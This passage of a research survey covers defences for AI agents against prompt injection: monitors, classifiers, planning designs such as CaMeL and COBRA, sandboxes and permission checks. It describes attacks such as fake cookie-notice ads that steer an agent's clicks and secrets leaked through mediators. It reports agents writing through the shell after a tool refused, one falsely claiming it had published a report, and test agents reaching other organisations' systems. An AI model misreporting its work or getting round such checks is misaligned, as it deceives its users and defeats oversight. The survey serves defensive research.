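Reflection tested adding a short policy to the developer's standing instructions that says tool results can supply facts but not new instructions. Its model, Beam, followed a planted command in 3.1 percent of 949 runs without the policy and 0.3 percent with it. On a second set of 560 runs, the rate fell from 3.6 percent to zero. The policy also helped weaker models, though GPT-OSS-120B still followed 11.6 percent of the attacks on the second set, down from 38.6 percent. The tests used tool-calling agents, and every attack used the same template, in which the attacker posed as the user.

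### Classifiers for input and monitors for actions

An input classifier checks a message or web page for injections before the agent uses it. On the 50 high-risk cases from *RedTeamCUA*, Liao and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source filters, and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for planted text. The best version detected only 30 percent of the injections.

Many safety classifiers look for dangerous subjects, such as bomb-making, but an injection may ask for something people do every day. "Upload the invoice to this folder" is harmless when it comes from the user but may be an attack when it appears in an email. A classifier given only the email can't determine whether the user would want the upload. This may explain why Qwen Guard and Llama Guard helped so little in the *INFUSE* experiment.

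Injections are rare compared with ordinary messages, so even an accurate filter may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 90 percent of injections but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages. In every 10,000 messages, it flags about 100 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 injections, so fewer than one in 100 alerts is genuine. If every alert stops the agent, the user may switch the filter off.

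An action monitor compares each action the agent proposes with the user's request. In the invoice task, it could flag an email to an unknown address even if the stranger's message looked innocent. Shaw tested a monitor that used a second language model to review each tool call by GPT-5.6 Terra. The monitor blocked 6 percent of legitimate calls and missed the only successful attack. One attack is too few to estimate how often such a monitor misses attacks, but the false alarm rate is based on hundreds of decisions.

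Operator's built-in checks show that monitoring can stop many attacks. When Operator attempted the 50 high-risk tasks from start to finish, its injection detector stopped 30 attacks and its requests for confirmation stopped another three. Five attacks succeeded, compared with 21 when Operator could continue despite these checks. The lower figure assumes that a person would stop the agent at every relevant warning.

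A monitor that judges clicks has the same problem as a permission check, because it relies on a screen that the attacker may have influenced. An injection can also mislead a language-model judge, so Liao and colleagues used a program to check whether the harm was completed.

### What the developers report

AI companies describe their models' risks in documents called system cards. The tests change from one model to the next, so the figures below show a general direction but aren't strictly comparable.

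| Model | What the agent used | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | A computer | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | A computer | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A computer | 1 | About 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Code, tools or a screen | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Code, tools or a screen | 15 | 5.5% |
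| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Code, tools or a screen | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Code, tools or a screen | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), are the clearest evidence here about screen control with and without safeguards. Safeguards cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter, but it remained above half. The Mythos Preview figure comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card. That summary gives two different rates for the model on another test, so the 0.4 percent is best treated as approximate. If it is roughly right and the tests are similar, then within months a single attack on screen control became far less likely to work.

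TechFeed reports that the test for Opus 5 had 28 scenarios and 1,130 broadly applicable attacks. Gray Swan developed it with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and a US government centre for AI standards. It replaced an older benchmark that Claude models had nearly saturated. The overall rates combine screen control with coding and tool use, so the rate for screen control alone could be higher or lower than the overall 2.0 percent after 15 attempts.

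The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser test scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of those the agent would meet, the rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent and still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes. Real attackers can also choose scenarios that aren't typical.

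An earlier browser test shows how much safeguards can vary in effectiveness. In late 2025, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work, and counted only attacks that the agent encountered. Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.0 percent without safeguards, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards and 1.4 percent with an improved set.

OpenAI and Google have published fewer comparable figures than Anthropic. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reported a single injection score, for known attacks through connectors, and Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models reported none. OpenAI's score therefore doesn't cover attacks on agents that control a screen. Outsiders have to rely on tests such as *RedTeamCUA* and *INFUSE* instead. The missing figures don't mean that either company's agents are less secure than Anthropic's.

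### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can perform well against known attacks and fail once an attacker studies it. For example, a classifier that recognises "ignore the user's request" may miss an instruction disguised as a polite note about company policy. Shaw cites a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues designed new attacks against eight published defences for agents and broke all of them, with success rates above 50 percent. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a later study, found the same pattern in defences against both injection and jailbreaking.

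Reflection tested its Beam model with one fixed attack, which rarely worked. It also commissioned Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade, an adaptive automated attacker that can make up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Shade's individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios at least one worked. Gray Swan used different scenarios and software, so comparing the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Shade had trained against Claude models, and an attacker trained against Beam might have done better.

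People also find working attacks. Nguyen and colleagues describe a public competition, whose results appeared in March 2026, in which participants made more than 8,000 successful attacks on 13 models across 41 realistic scenarios. They succeeded at least once against every model, including some with additional defences.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning the same month. The low injection success rates for newer models are consistent with both warnings, because a test can show that a model resists the attacks tried but can't rule out that a new attack will succeed.

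In an account of its engineering work, Anthropic describes a similar limit to its own model-level defences, which are system prompts, classifiers, training, and probes that look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity. It calls these defences strong, but says they only influence what an agent tends to do and don't restrict what it can do.

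## Planning before the agent looks at the screen

Training and filters make an agent less likely to obey the stranger's email, but the model that reads the email still chooses the next action. Another defence divides the work between two models. One writes the plan after reading only the user's request, and the other reads the screen and the email but can't change the plan, so even a persuasive message from the stranger can't add a step.

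### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a design that uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries out actions and passes material between the models.

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email.
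2. The controller fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model never receives the email or the summary. Willison allowed one exception, for answers from a fixed list, because the controller can check those before passing them on. He called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats it. The summary can also contain a stranger's request to the user, such as to paste private data into a website.

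An attacker can also leave the plan alone and change a value it uses, like the ID in the smart-home example. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind built a system called CaMeL to address this weakness. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the researchers' example, in which a user asks an agent to send Bob a document. An attacker who can write in the meeting notes gets the quarantined model to return a different address for Bob.

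CaMeL's planner writes the task as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. A security rule can then block an email, or require the user's approval, if the recipient's address came from untrusted text. The DeepMind researchers still didn't consider injection fully solved, partly because someone has to write and maintain these rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tools for tasks such as banking and messaging, CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences and lost comparatively little usefulness.

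### Why a screen is harder to plan for

CaMeL's rules suit functions with named fields, such as one that sends email. A click gives the rules little to check because its effect depends on what is under the pointer.

An agent also seems to need each new screen to choose its next action. A planner without access to the laptop's screen has no information about whether the mail program is open, where its buttons are, or whether an update notice is covering them.

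Foerster and colleagues built CaMeL-NOVA on the idea that a planner can predict most of these situations, even though it can't see which one applies. The planner writes a branch for each situation it predicts, using a three-step pattern.

1. To observe, the second model describes the current screen, or the agent's software fetches the text of the interface elements.
2. To verify, a function called `verify_hypothesis` has a model compare this description with a condition in the plan, such as "a cookie notice is visible". It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
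3. To act, the interpreter takes the branch for that answer. If the branch contains a click, a function called `find` has the second model locate the element that the planner described.

A much simplified plan for the invoice task could look like this:

```
repeat 50 times:
    view = describe_screen()
    if verify(view, "the mail program shows an unread message"):
        click(find("the topmost unread message"))
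        view = describe_screen()
        if verify(view, "the open message has an invoice attached"):
            click(find("the button that saves the attachment"))
            type("Invoices")
            press(ENTER)
    else if verify(view, "the mail program is closed"):
        click(find("the mail program's icon"))
    else:
        do_nothing()
```

A real plan needs many more fallbacks. It might describe the same button in several ways in case `find` fails, and compare screenshots to see whether a click changed anything. The developers' standing instructions include routines for common situations such as cookie notices, so the planner doesn't have to write them for each task.

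CaMeL-NOVA's plans contained 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches on average, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half the steps were fallbacks that a given run didn't use. The longer plans helped CaMeL-NOVA complete more tasks. With up to three attempts per task, it completed 35 of 60, whereas a version without `verify_hypothesis` or the detailed planning instructions completed 11.

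### What the plan guarantees

As before, let *d* be the developer's instructions, *u* the user's request and each *o* an observation. CaMeL-NOVA's planner produces the plan π from the first two alone:

π = *g*(*d*, *u*).

The action at step *t* is then

*a*ₜ = π(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ),

and it has to be one of the calls written in π. Observations can determine which branch the interpreter takes and what values it uses, but they can't change π. This is control-flow integrity, the guarantee that untrusted content can't add, remove or reorder the steps of the plan.

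In the invoice task, the stranger's message might persuade the second model that it should forward last month's invoice. The model can put this in its description of the screen, but the interpreter uses the description only to test the planner's conditions. The plan has no step for writing an email, so the interpreter does not run one.

The guarantee depends on the planner receiving no untrusted text and the interpreter working correctly. A user who pastes the stranger's message into the request loses the protection.

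Control-flow integrity covers which calls the agent makes, but not everything those calls may do. The stranger could include a picture of a "save" button that links to a malicious website. If `find` returns the picture's coordinates, the interpreter makes the planned click and opens the website. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) criticise CaMeL-NOVA for this reason in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*. A model that attackers can mislead still chooses the coordinates, so fixing the program in advance doesn't determine what a click will do.

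### The cost in usefulness

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. For most tasks, a script checks whether the agent succeeded. The benchmark counts the other 30 as successes by default.

The design retained up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working normally, had solved 109 of the tasks that scripts can check, with one attempt at each and a limit of 15 steps. With CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 62 of those 109 (57 percent) within five attempts, but only 31 (28 percent) on the first attempt.

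| Attempts allowed | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 109 tasks it had solved normally | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, all 339 tasks that scripts can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 (28.4%) | 51 (15.0%) |
| 2 | 46 (42.2%) | 70 (20.6%) |
| 3 | 57 (52.3%) | 77 (22.7%) |
| 4 | 61 (56.0%) | Not tested |
| 5 | 62 (56.9%) | Not tested |

Repeated attempts help because the planner works without seeing the screen, and another plan may include a branch that the first lacked. If every attempt had an independent 28.4 percent chance of success, about 81 percent of the tasks would have succeeded within five attempts. The actual figure was 57 percent, which suggests that some tasks were much harder to plan than others.

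Scoring over several attempts also requires a way to recognise the successful one. On a benchmark, a script does this, and each attempt starts with a fresh computer. On the user's laptop, a failed attempt may have moved or renamed some of the invoices. The first-attempt score is therefore closer to what a user would experience. But 28 percent may exaggerate the loss, because Claude, which had solved all 109 tasks once, might not have solved them all again even without the defence.

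The reported gain of up to 19 percent for smaller models also depends on repeated attempts. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, scored 24.4 percent on OSWorld by itself and 29.0 percent with CaMeL-NOVA, a relative increase of 19 percent. But it had three attempts per task with CaMeL-NOVA and only one by itself. With one attempt per task in both cases, and leaving out the 30 automatic successes, UI-TARS solved 60 tasks by itself and 51 with CaMeL-NOVA.

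The planner had more influence on the results than the model that looked at the screen. Of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved by itself, CaMeL-NOVA completed 39 to 41 within five attempts, whether UI-TARS, Claude or the open model OpenCUA-32B read the screen. Among nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12, Grok-4 10, and the others four to six each.

Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a Microsoft system whose planner writes one step at a time. They let the planner see yes-or-no answers about the screen so that it could choose between branches. They limited the number of steps and questions because enough yes-or-no answers could reveal what was on the screen. This version completed 40 of the 60 tasks within five attempts, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times as many for CaMeL-NOVA.

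### A fake cookie notice

In branch steering, an attacker changes what the second model reports so that the agent takes a permitted branch of the plan or uses a false value in one. The attacker doesn't need to add instructions to the plan.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. In a typical web plan, if a cookie notice is visible, the agent finds and clicks the button that accepts cookies. The second model found the button in the advertisement, and the click took the agent to the attacker's website. The planner couldn't have specified which notice was genuine because it had never seen the page.

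Advertising services usually check where a banner leads, which would block a direct link to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues got around this by first sending the agent to a harmless site that didn't check its advertisements. A second fake cookie notice there linked to the attacker's site. This works if the plan includes steps for handling cookies on more than one page.

The attack always worked when the plan's cookie routine closely followed the standard example. It could fail when the plan searched only for elements the page marked as buttons, because a simple image advertisement contains none. More specific searches could therefore make the agent harder to steer.

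An attacker can send the agent to another website by making just one call to `find` return the wrong result. Foerster and colleagues argue that more serious attacks depend more on what the plan already contains. To redirect a payment, for example, an attacker would need a plan that already includes one, and would have to mislead the second model about both the recipient and the confirmation button. Stealing data would require a plan that both reads and sends something. These conditions make such attacks less common, but they remain possible because users do ask agents to make payments and forward documents.

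### Two checks and their results

In the first check that Foerster and colleagues tested, another model receives the page's underlying structure and judges whether the proposed click fits the planner's description. This can expose an image advertisement because the structure labels it as an advertisement. It fails against an advertisement that contains its own web code, because the attacker can change the label to one for a cookie notice. The second check adds an independent model that compares the screenshot with the first model's answer.

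| Check | Attack | Attacks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure | Image advertisement | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Page structure and screenshot | Advertisement with its own code | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

Most of the false alarms were genuine cookie notices. The numbers are small, and the two checks were tested against different attacks, so the results don't show which check is better. An agent with both checks used 6.6 times as many tokens as an undefended one.

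A second attack changed the pixels in a banner on a drug information site. The user wanted a database of natural products, but UI-TARS clicked on a particular drug and explained that the drug was a natural product. The attack got past both checks because the click landed on a real link outside the banner and the explanation fitted the request. The researchers needed full access to UI-TARS to calculate the pixel changes, and they didn't test whether the same image would work on other models.

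### Limits on each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem more widely and proposed a stronger defence called COBRA. Its benchmark has 101 tasks, including bank transfers and changes to drug doses. Attacks succeeded in 89.5 percent of cases against the plain two-model design and 94.4 percent against an ordinary agent. An attack counted as successful as soon as a harmful request broke the limits for that point in the task, even if the attacker had not achieved their larger goal.

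One group of nine attacks tried to introduce an action that wasn't in the plan. The two-model design should prevent this, but eight of the attacks succeeded. Zingrillo and colleagues don't explain why, but they judged attacks by the requests that left the computer, and a planned click on the wrong element can send a request that the user never wanted. The design did block all 51 injection attacks taken from another benchmark, OS-Harm.

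COBRA's planner adds limits to each branch before the agent sees any untrusted content. The limits can cover websites, operations and values. If a branch permits a payment of $40, separate software blocks a request for $80, regardless of what the second model reported. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the researchers' own benchmark and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs.

This protection depends on software being able to determine what a request will do. COBRA can use an approved description of a website's operations, but few sites publish one. Without one, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. In another set of tests, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without these descriptions because they used a permitted site for the wrong purpose, but all 19 failed when COBRA had the descriptions.

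COBRA checks web requests and calls to tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside services. It doesn't check files that a desktop program writes to disk or email that a mail program sends directly. In the invoice task, the plan would still restrict the agent's steps, but if a misplaced click deleted an invoice, COBRA might have no request to inspect.

### Whether the lost usefulness can come back

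Researchers agree that planning in advance currently makes some agents less capable. They disagree about how much of this loss better engineering can recover.

Foerster and colleagues are optimistic because computer tasks proved more predictable than they seemed and better planners produced better results. COBRA provides some support. In that study, the planner wrote five plans and merged them into one with more fallbacks, which raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105 out of 361. When the agent could make up to five separate attempts, it completed 133.

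The same study shows that the loss hasn't disappeared with newer models. Each agent in this comparison had up to five attempts per task.

| Model reading the screen | Ordinary agent | COBRA | COBRA's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 36.8% | GPT-5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% | Kimi K2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% | Claude Sonnet 5 |

UI-TARS gained from having a much stronger model write its plans. The other two models did their own planning in both arrangements, so their results are a better measure of how much planning before seeing the screen reduces performance. Sonnet 5's results also varied by program. With COBRA it completed 14 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 35 without it, but 18 code editor tasks, compared with 14.

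Piet and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the interface. They want websites to offer complete, trustworthy functions with known effects, so that a planner can write "add this item to the basket" without predicting every click. They examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and judged that a program written in advance could complete all of them if such functions existed. Existing interfaces support far fewer tasks; the one for WebArena's forum supports 33 percent of the forum tasks.

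In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built these interfaces by hand and tested the idea on 581 WebArena tasks. Their agent, Baya, completed 77.8 percent. An agent that had the same kind of interface but chose each action as it went completed 66.7 percent, and one with only a browser completed 55.1 percent. In a separate test, no injection attacks succeeded against Baya, compared with 16.2 and 25.5 percent against the other two. Baya took an average of 327 seconds per task, whereas the others took less than 90. These agents operated websites, not whole computers, and the test didn't cover attacks that only change the outcome of a planned step. Still, the results show that an agent with suitable functions can plan in advance without becoming less useful.

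Better functions can't help when the user wants the agent to take its instructions from the content it reads. If the request is "do whatever my boss's email says", nobody can write the steps before reading the email. Foerster and colleagues, Piet and colleagues, and Chow and colleagues all accept this as a fundamental limit. An agent can copy a list of jobs from an email into the user's calendar, because it treats the jobs only as text, but carrying out an open-ended list of jobs would let the email's author influence the plan.

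The remaining disagreement is about how often people will make such requests. Piet and colleagues found none in WebArena, but its tasks are self-contained requests written for a benchmark. Telling an always-on agent to "deal with my mail" is not a self-contained request. The planner could prepare branches for common cases, such as a supplier sending a link to an invoice. Each added branch makes the agent more useful but gives an attacker another permitted path.

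Piet and colleagues suggest having the agent plan in advance by default and letting it revise the plan only for tasks that need it. The user would then keep control-flow integrity when the agent files invoices, but lose it when asking the agent to do what a message says, unless the message came from someone the user trusted to instruct the agent.

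## Sandboxes and permission checks on each action

Suppose that training, filters and planning have all failed, and the model that read the stranger's email now requests a command that would send last month's invoice to an outside address. Two kinds of defence can still stop the command, and both are designed for a model that may be fooled. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, whatever its reason for trying. An action check is a program outside the model that allows or refuses each request, based on the user's task and on whose text influenced the request.

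### Types of sandbox

| Boundary | What the agent still shares with the user | How the invoices get in |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The operating system's kernel | The user connects a folder |
| Virtual machine, a complete second operating system | The hardware and the software that divides it | The user copies or shares a folder |
| Separate user account | The operating system, installed programs and network | The user changes the folder's permissions |
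| Microsoft's agent workspace, a separate account with its own desktop | The same copy of Windows | The user grants access to a personal folder such as Documents |

An attacker can escape from a container by exploiting a bug in the shared kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the attacker also needs a flaw in the virtualisation software, but a virtual machine uses more memory and starts more slowly than a container. A separate account adds almost no overhead, but the agent can still read any file that is open to all accounts.

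An agent that operates a screen needs a sandbox that includes the screen. If only its shell commands run in a container, the agent can still click on anything on the user's desktop. A virtual machine and Microsoft's workspace provide a separate desktop, and a container can be set up with one.

Operating systems can also restrict a single program and everything it starts. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, restricted an agent this way with nono, a tool that relies on macOS's built-in Seatbelt system. The agent can't lift the restrictions during a session, and any program it launches inherits them. This closes the gap that let some programming agents write to a protected location through the shell after their file tool had refused. Gore ran only basic checks that the controls worked, so the results don't show how well the controls would resist a determined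 attacker.

None of these boundaries protects the invoices themselves, because the agent needs access to them to do its job.

### Does a sandbox make injection harmless?

A sandbox keeps an agent from doing harm if the sandbox contains nothing valuable, has no route out, and produces nothing that an outside program trusts. The sandbox's boundary must also withstand attack. Each of these conditions is hard to meet.

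A sandbox is safer when it holds nothing valuable, but containers often hold passwords and access keys in environment variables, settings that any command in the container can read. Goel (2026) tested this with a GPT-5.1 agent in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*. Without added protection, the agent exposed secrets from its environment in all ten runs. A developer can remove the keys, but some data has to stay. An agent that processes invoices, for example, needs access to them. An attacker could also make it delete genuine invoices or file a forged one, and neither attack requires escaping the container. Giving the agent a copy of the invoice folder would at least let the user recover the originals.

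In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran a programming agent in a container with no network access and with protected files set to read-only. None of the 50 attack runs caused harm. The agent completed all 18 runs of harmless tasks that needed only local files, but failed all 14 that required it to send something. An invoice agent without a network connection couldn't fetch new mail. Allowing it to connect only to the mail provider would offer limited protection, since a login that can read mail can usually send it too.

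A sandbox protects less if a program outside it acts on the agent's output without checking it. Goel describes a sandboxed programming agent that can start a build pipeline, a service that automatically tests and installs code. The pipeline runs outside the sandbox and often has more access than the agent, so a script the agent writes can do things the agent can't. In the test of this setup, pipeline scripts leaked secrets in all ten unprotected runs. The invoice agent has a similar problem if an accounting program automatically pays every invoice that appears in the folder.

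In incidents that came to light in July 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached other organisations' systems. Both companies later paused some of their training or testing.

A sandbox can meet all these conditions for a narrow job, such as turning copies of old invoices into a spreadsheet that the user checks. For an everyday task like filing new mail, it fails to meet at least two of them.

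### What a guard and a sandbox each see

Singh and Srinivasa also tested a guard, which checks each tool call before it runs. The guard and the sandbox receive different information about the same action.

| Action | Available to the guard | Available to the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path the agent gave | The file that the path leads to |
| Write a file | The path the agent gave | Whether that location allows writing |
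| Send data to a service | The service's name and the data | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The command's text | The files and network the command tries to use |

In one attack, the agent wrote to a protected file through an alias, a second path to the same file. The guard alone allowed the write because the alias wasn't on its list, but the sandbox blocked it. However, the sandbox cannot detect whether data being sent to an approved service includes a password.

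A developer might combine the sandbox and the guard and add a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends whatever requests the guard approves. The agent can then upload a report without its own network connection. The larger of the two main experiments tested this combination on 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones, running each task twice under every arrangement.

| Defence | Attack runs that caused harm | Harmless runs completed |
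|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with a mediator | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Both, with a mediator that looks for secrets | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The mediator restored the lost uploads but also delivered secrets, because the guard had approved the destination without checking what the agent was sending there. In the last arrangement, the mediator refused any request that contained a complete line from the file of secrets. One attack got past this check by sending the secret value without the label at the start of its line.

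A follow-up used an existing guard, SafeAgents, and sandbox, OpenShell. Adding the researchers' mediator restored the uploads again, and in both runs of one attack it delivered the whole file of secrets in encoded form. The guard used a language model to judge some requests, but in 12 of 18 cases the model didn't give a usable answer. A later replay suggests it had reached its output limit. The guard blocked those requests by default, and the researchers left the affected runs out of the results.

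They then wrote a rule that allowed only one fixed public message, in a few exact forms. It stopped both attack runs, but also both harmless uploads, because the agent had typed a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. After each refusal, the agent claimed that it had published the report. A revised rule accepted this variant and allowed both harmless uploads while still blocking the attacks. This approach works when someone can write out the permitted message in advance, which isn't possible for a reply to a supplier. The experiments used one small local model and tasks that the researchers wrote, so the table's rates may not apply to other agents.

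### A hijacked decision and a harmful result

An attack success rate can combine two separate events. The model may request something outside the user's task, and the service may then carry it out. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates them. Let *C* be 1 if the request is outside the task's permissions and 0 otherwise, and let *E* be 1 if the service executes it. Then harm is

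*H* = *C* · *E*.

A permission check can change *E* without affecting *C*. Hagverdiyev measured this with a method called paired replay. A model read an injected instruction and made one request. The software then submitted that exact request under several permission schemes, resetting the files and other data each time. If the model instead ran separately under each scheme, it might attempt a deletion under one and a harmless read under another, which would make the second look safer than it is.

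The experiment covered 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with five local models of up to 8 billion parameters. After reading the injected text, the models made 6,374 valid decisions, of which 2,054 were requests outside the task. With a broad login, the service carried out 1,649 of these. The rate of harm ranged from 8.9 percent of decisions for Qwen3 4B to 37.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. With permissions limited to the actions and files each task needed, the service carried out none, although the models were hijacked just as often.

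The design almost guarantees zero violations, because the same list of permitted actions defines a violation and enforces the limit. Hagverdiyev supplied that list for every task, so the experiment doesn't show whether software could derive it from a user's request. Checking actions against the list also can't detect harm from permitted actions, such as filing a forged invoice in the right folder.

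The effect on ordinary work is more informative. The limited permissions blocked no request that the task allowed. After a refusal, the models' next step was acceptable in 54 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. An acceptable step could simply be to stop, so this doesn't measure completed tasks. A small extension on AgentDojo measured completion. With broad permissions, 11 of 24 attacked runs met the attacker's goal and 5 completed the user's task. With limited permissions, none met the attacker's goal and 6 completed the user's task.

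### Mandatory access control

Mandatory access control means a system enforces fixed rules that the programs it controls can't change. SELinux applies it to programs on Linux. Ji and colleagues adapted the idea for agents in a system called SEAgent. It labels tools in advance and applies general rules to the labels, so it doesn't need a separate list of permissions for every task.

In SEAgent, each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. Two more labels record whether its results are trustworthy and whether they are private. SEAgent draws a graph of how information has moved during the task and refuses a request if the graph matches a forbidden pattern. For example, one rule forbids a write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered outside information led to it.

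Suppose the invoice agent has separate tools for reading mail, sending mail and saving attachments. SEAgent would handle the stranger's message as follows.

1. The user asks the agent to file the invoices, and SEAgent starts a graph that links the user to the agent.
2. The agent opens the stranger's message. The mail reader is labelled as an unfiltered outside source, so the graph now has a link from that source to the agent.
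3. The model obeys the message and requests an email with last month's invoice attached. Sending mail is labelled as a highly sensitive write operation.
4. The graph would now contain a path from the mail reader, through the agent, to the sending tool. This matches the rule, so SEAgent refuses and the invoice stays on the laptop.
5. The agent moves on to an honest supplier's message and tries to save the attachment. The path again begins at the mail reader. If saving is labelled as moderately sensitive, SEAgent refuses this too.

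The user could make the task possible by labeling saving as low-sensitivity, but the stranger could then also influence what the agent saves. The rule doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack, so it treats honest and malicious messages alike.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14 percent to zero. Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure how SEAgent affected the share of tool calls that were correct. With the system's memory component on, that share fell from 72.97 to 68.29 percent. Without that component, SEAgent did better than an unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or at least three, but worse on tasks with two.

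The loss in completed tasks is probably greater on AgentDojo. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) examined 33 of its tasks whose correct solution includes an action such as sending or paying, with sensitive details such as a recipient. In 13 of them, at least one of those details appeared only in the material the agent would read, not in the user's request. For example, a user might ask to invite "the same participants" as an earlier meeting. A rule against outside influence can block such tasks even when there is no attacker.

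SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless requests on API-Bank, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would stop the false alarms, but it would also let attackers get around the rule, since anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages. SEAgent also allows any request that matches no rule, so it stops only the patterns someone has thought to forbid. The tests used tool-calling agents. For an agent that operates a screen, "click" would be a single tool, and one sensitivity label would have to cover both opening a message and deleting a folder.

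### Information-flow labels and Conflux

SEAgent's rules are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and restricts what it may influence or where it may go. Such systems commonly give data an integrity label, which records how far to trust it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may receive it. Anything derived from labelled data inherits the labels, so a summary of the stranger's email would be as untrusted as the email, and a table made from the invoices would be as private as the invoices. Fides, the Microsoft system mentioned earlier, tracks both labels.

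Singh and Srinivasa tried a crude version of this, in which the agent lost network and shell access once it read the secrets file. The rule prevented all harm in six attack runs, but it also blocked every harmless upload, and the agent ran out of steps trying to find another way.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt designed Conflux, a system that records which people the data came from rather than a general level of trust. It allows an action only if everyone who influenced the action has permission for it.

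1. When the agent reads something, Conflux adds its recorded authors to the set of people influencing the task.
2. When the model proposes an action, Conflux looks up each person's permissions in the organisation's existing access system. It makes separate checks on who may read the data, who may see the result and whether anyone's consent is needed.
3. If every check passes, Conflux issues a certificate for that exact action.
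4. Just before the action runs, Conflux checks the certificate again and refuses if the action or the permissions have changed.

In one example, Ava asks an agent to create an event, which she has permission to do. If the agent has already read an outsider's document, Conflux checks the outsider's permission as well as Ava's, and blocks the action because the outsider has none. Conflux also blocks an action if it can't identify the author of content the agent has read.

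The proof that this prevents escalation assumes that every action passes through Conflux, that Conflux's records of influence are complete, and that the software implements the rule correctly. It also assumes that nothing can change between the last check and the action, and that the set of people is known and not empty. The last check addresses the kind of delay that makes action rebinding possible, but only if Conflux can identify exactly what the action will do. Conflux can't determine this from a click's coordinates.

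Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested Conflux's rule on 351 symbolic cases, without a language model, but they haven't measured how many real tasks an agent can complete under it. The task could be completed safely in 208 of the cases. The system wrongly refused 35 of these, or about 17 percent, when it counted everyone who might have written the data, and none when it had authenticated records of who had actually contributed. Both versions blocked all 48 cases that were open to attack, whereas checking only the person who made the request blocked none of them.

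### Moving the check into Android

A check inside the agent's own software covers only the actions that pass through that software. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the check into a modified version of Android, which can track private data between apps, files and notifications.

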